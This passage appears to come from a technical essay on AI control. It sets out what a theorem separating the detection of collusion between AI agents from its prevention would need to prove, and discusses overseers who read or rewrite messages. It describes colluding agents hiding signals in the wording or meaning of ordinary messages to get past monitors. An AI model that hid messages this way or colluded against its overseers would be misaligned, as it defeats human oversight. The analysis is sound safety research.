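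The separation theorem for generative tasks is only an analogy for the freight messages. Like the outputs of those tasks, ordinary prose has many acceptable versions, and comparing two of them reveals little about either. But the proof depends on encrypted questions of rising difficulty and an attacker that practises on the defender's model, and nothing in the freight messages corresponds to these.

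### What a separation theorem for collusion would have to state

A theorem that separates detection from prevention for colluding agents would have to specify the honest task, what each agent knows privately, and what the overseer can see, change and compute. It would then have to prove three things about the same agents and the same overseer:

1. Some pair of efficient colluders gains a substantial amount when the overseer does nothing, for example 50,000 euros a month.
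2. No efficient overseer can distinguish these colluders from honest agents with more than a negligible advantage.
3. A single efficient countermeasure, chosen in advance, prevents hidden collusion by every efficient pair of colluders without making honest agents' messages much less useful.

The example of eight wordings for a Tuesday delivery meets all three conditions if the overseer can only read messages when detecting collusion but may rewrite them when preventing it. The protocols of Lepinski and colleagues and of Alwen and colleagues do something similar for tasks with a fixed list of actions. None of these results covers free prose whose meaning depends on private facts. In such prose, preventing collusion conflicts with keeping messages useful, because a colluder can hide a signal in the meaning that the honest receiver needs.

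A fair comparison would also give the detector the same powers as the countermeasure. Gluch and Goldwasser give their detector and mitigator the same input and the same private notes. An overseer that may rewrite messages may also be able to rerun the receiver on a different wording with the same shared random numbers. This can expose even a scrambled code, so in the example of the eight wordings, detection and mitigation would then differ only in how much work they take.
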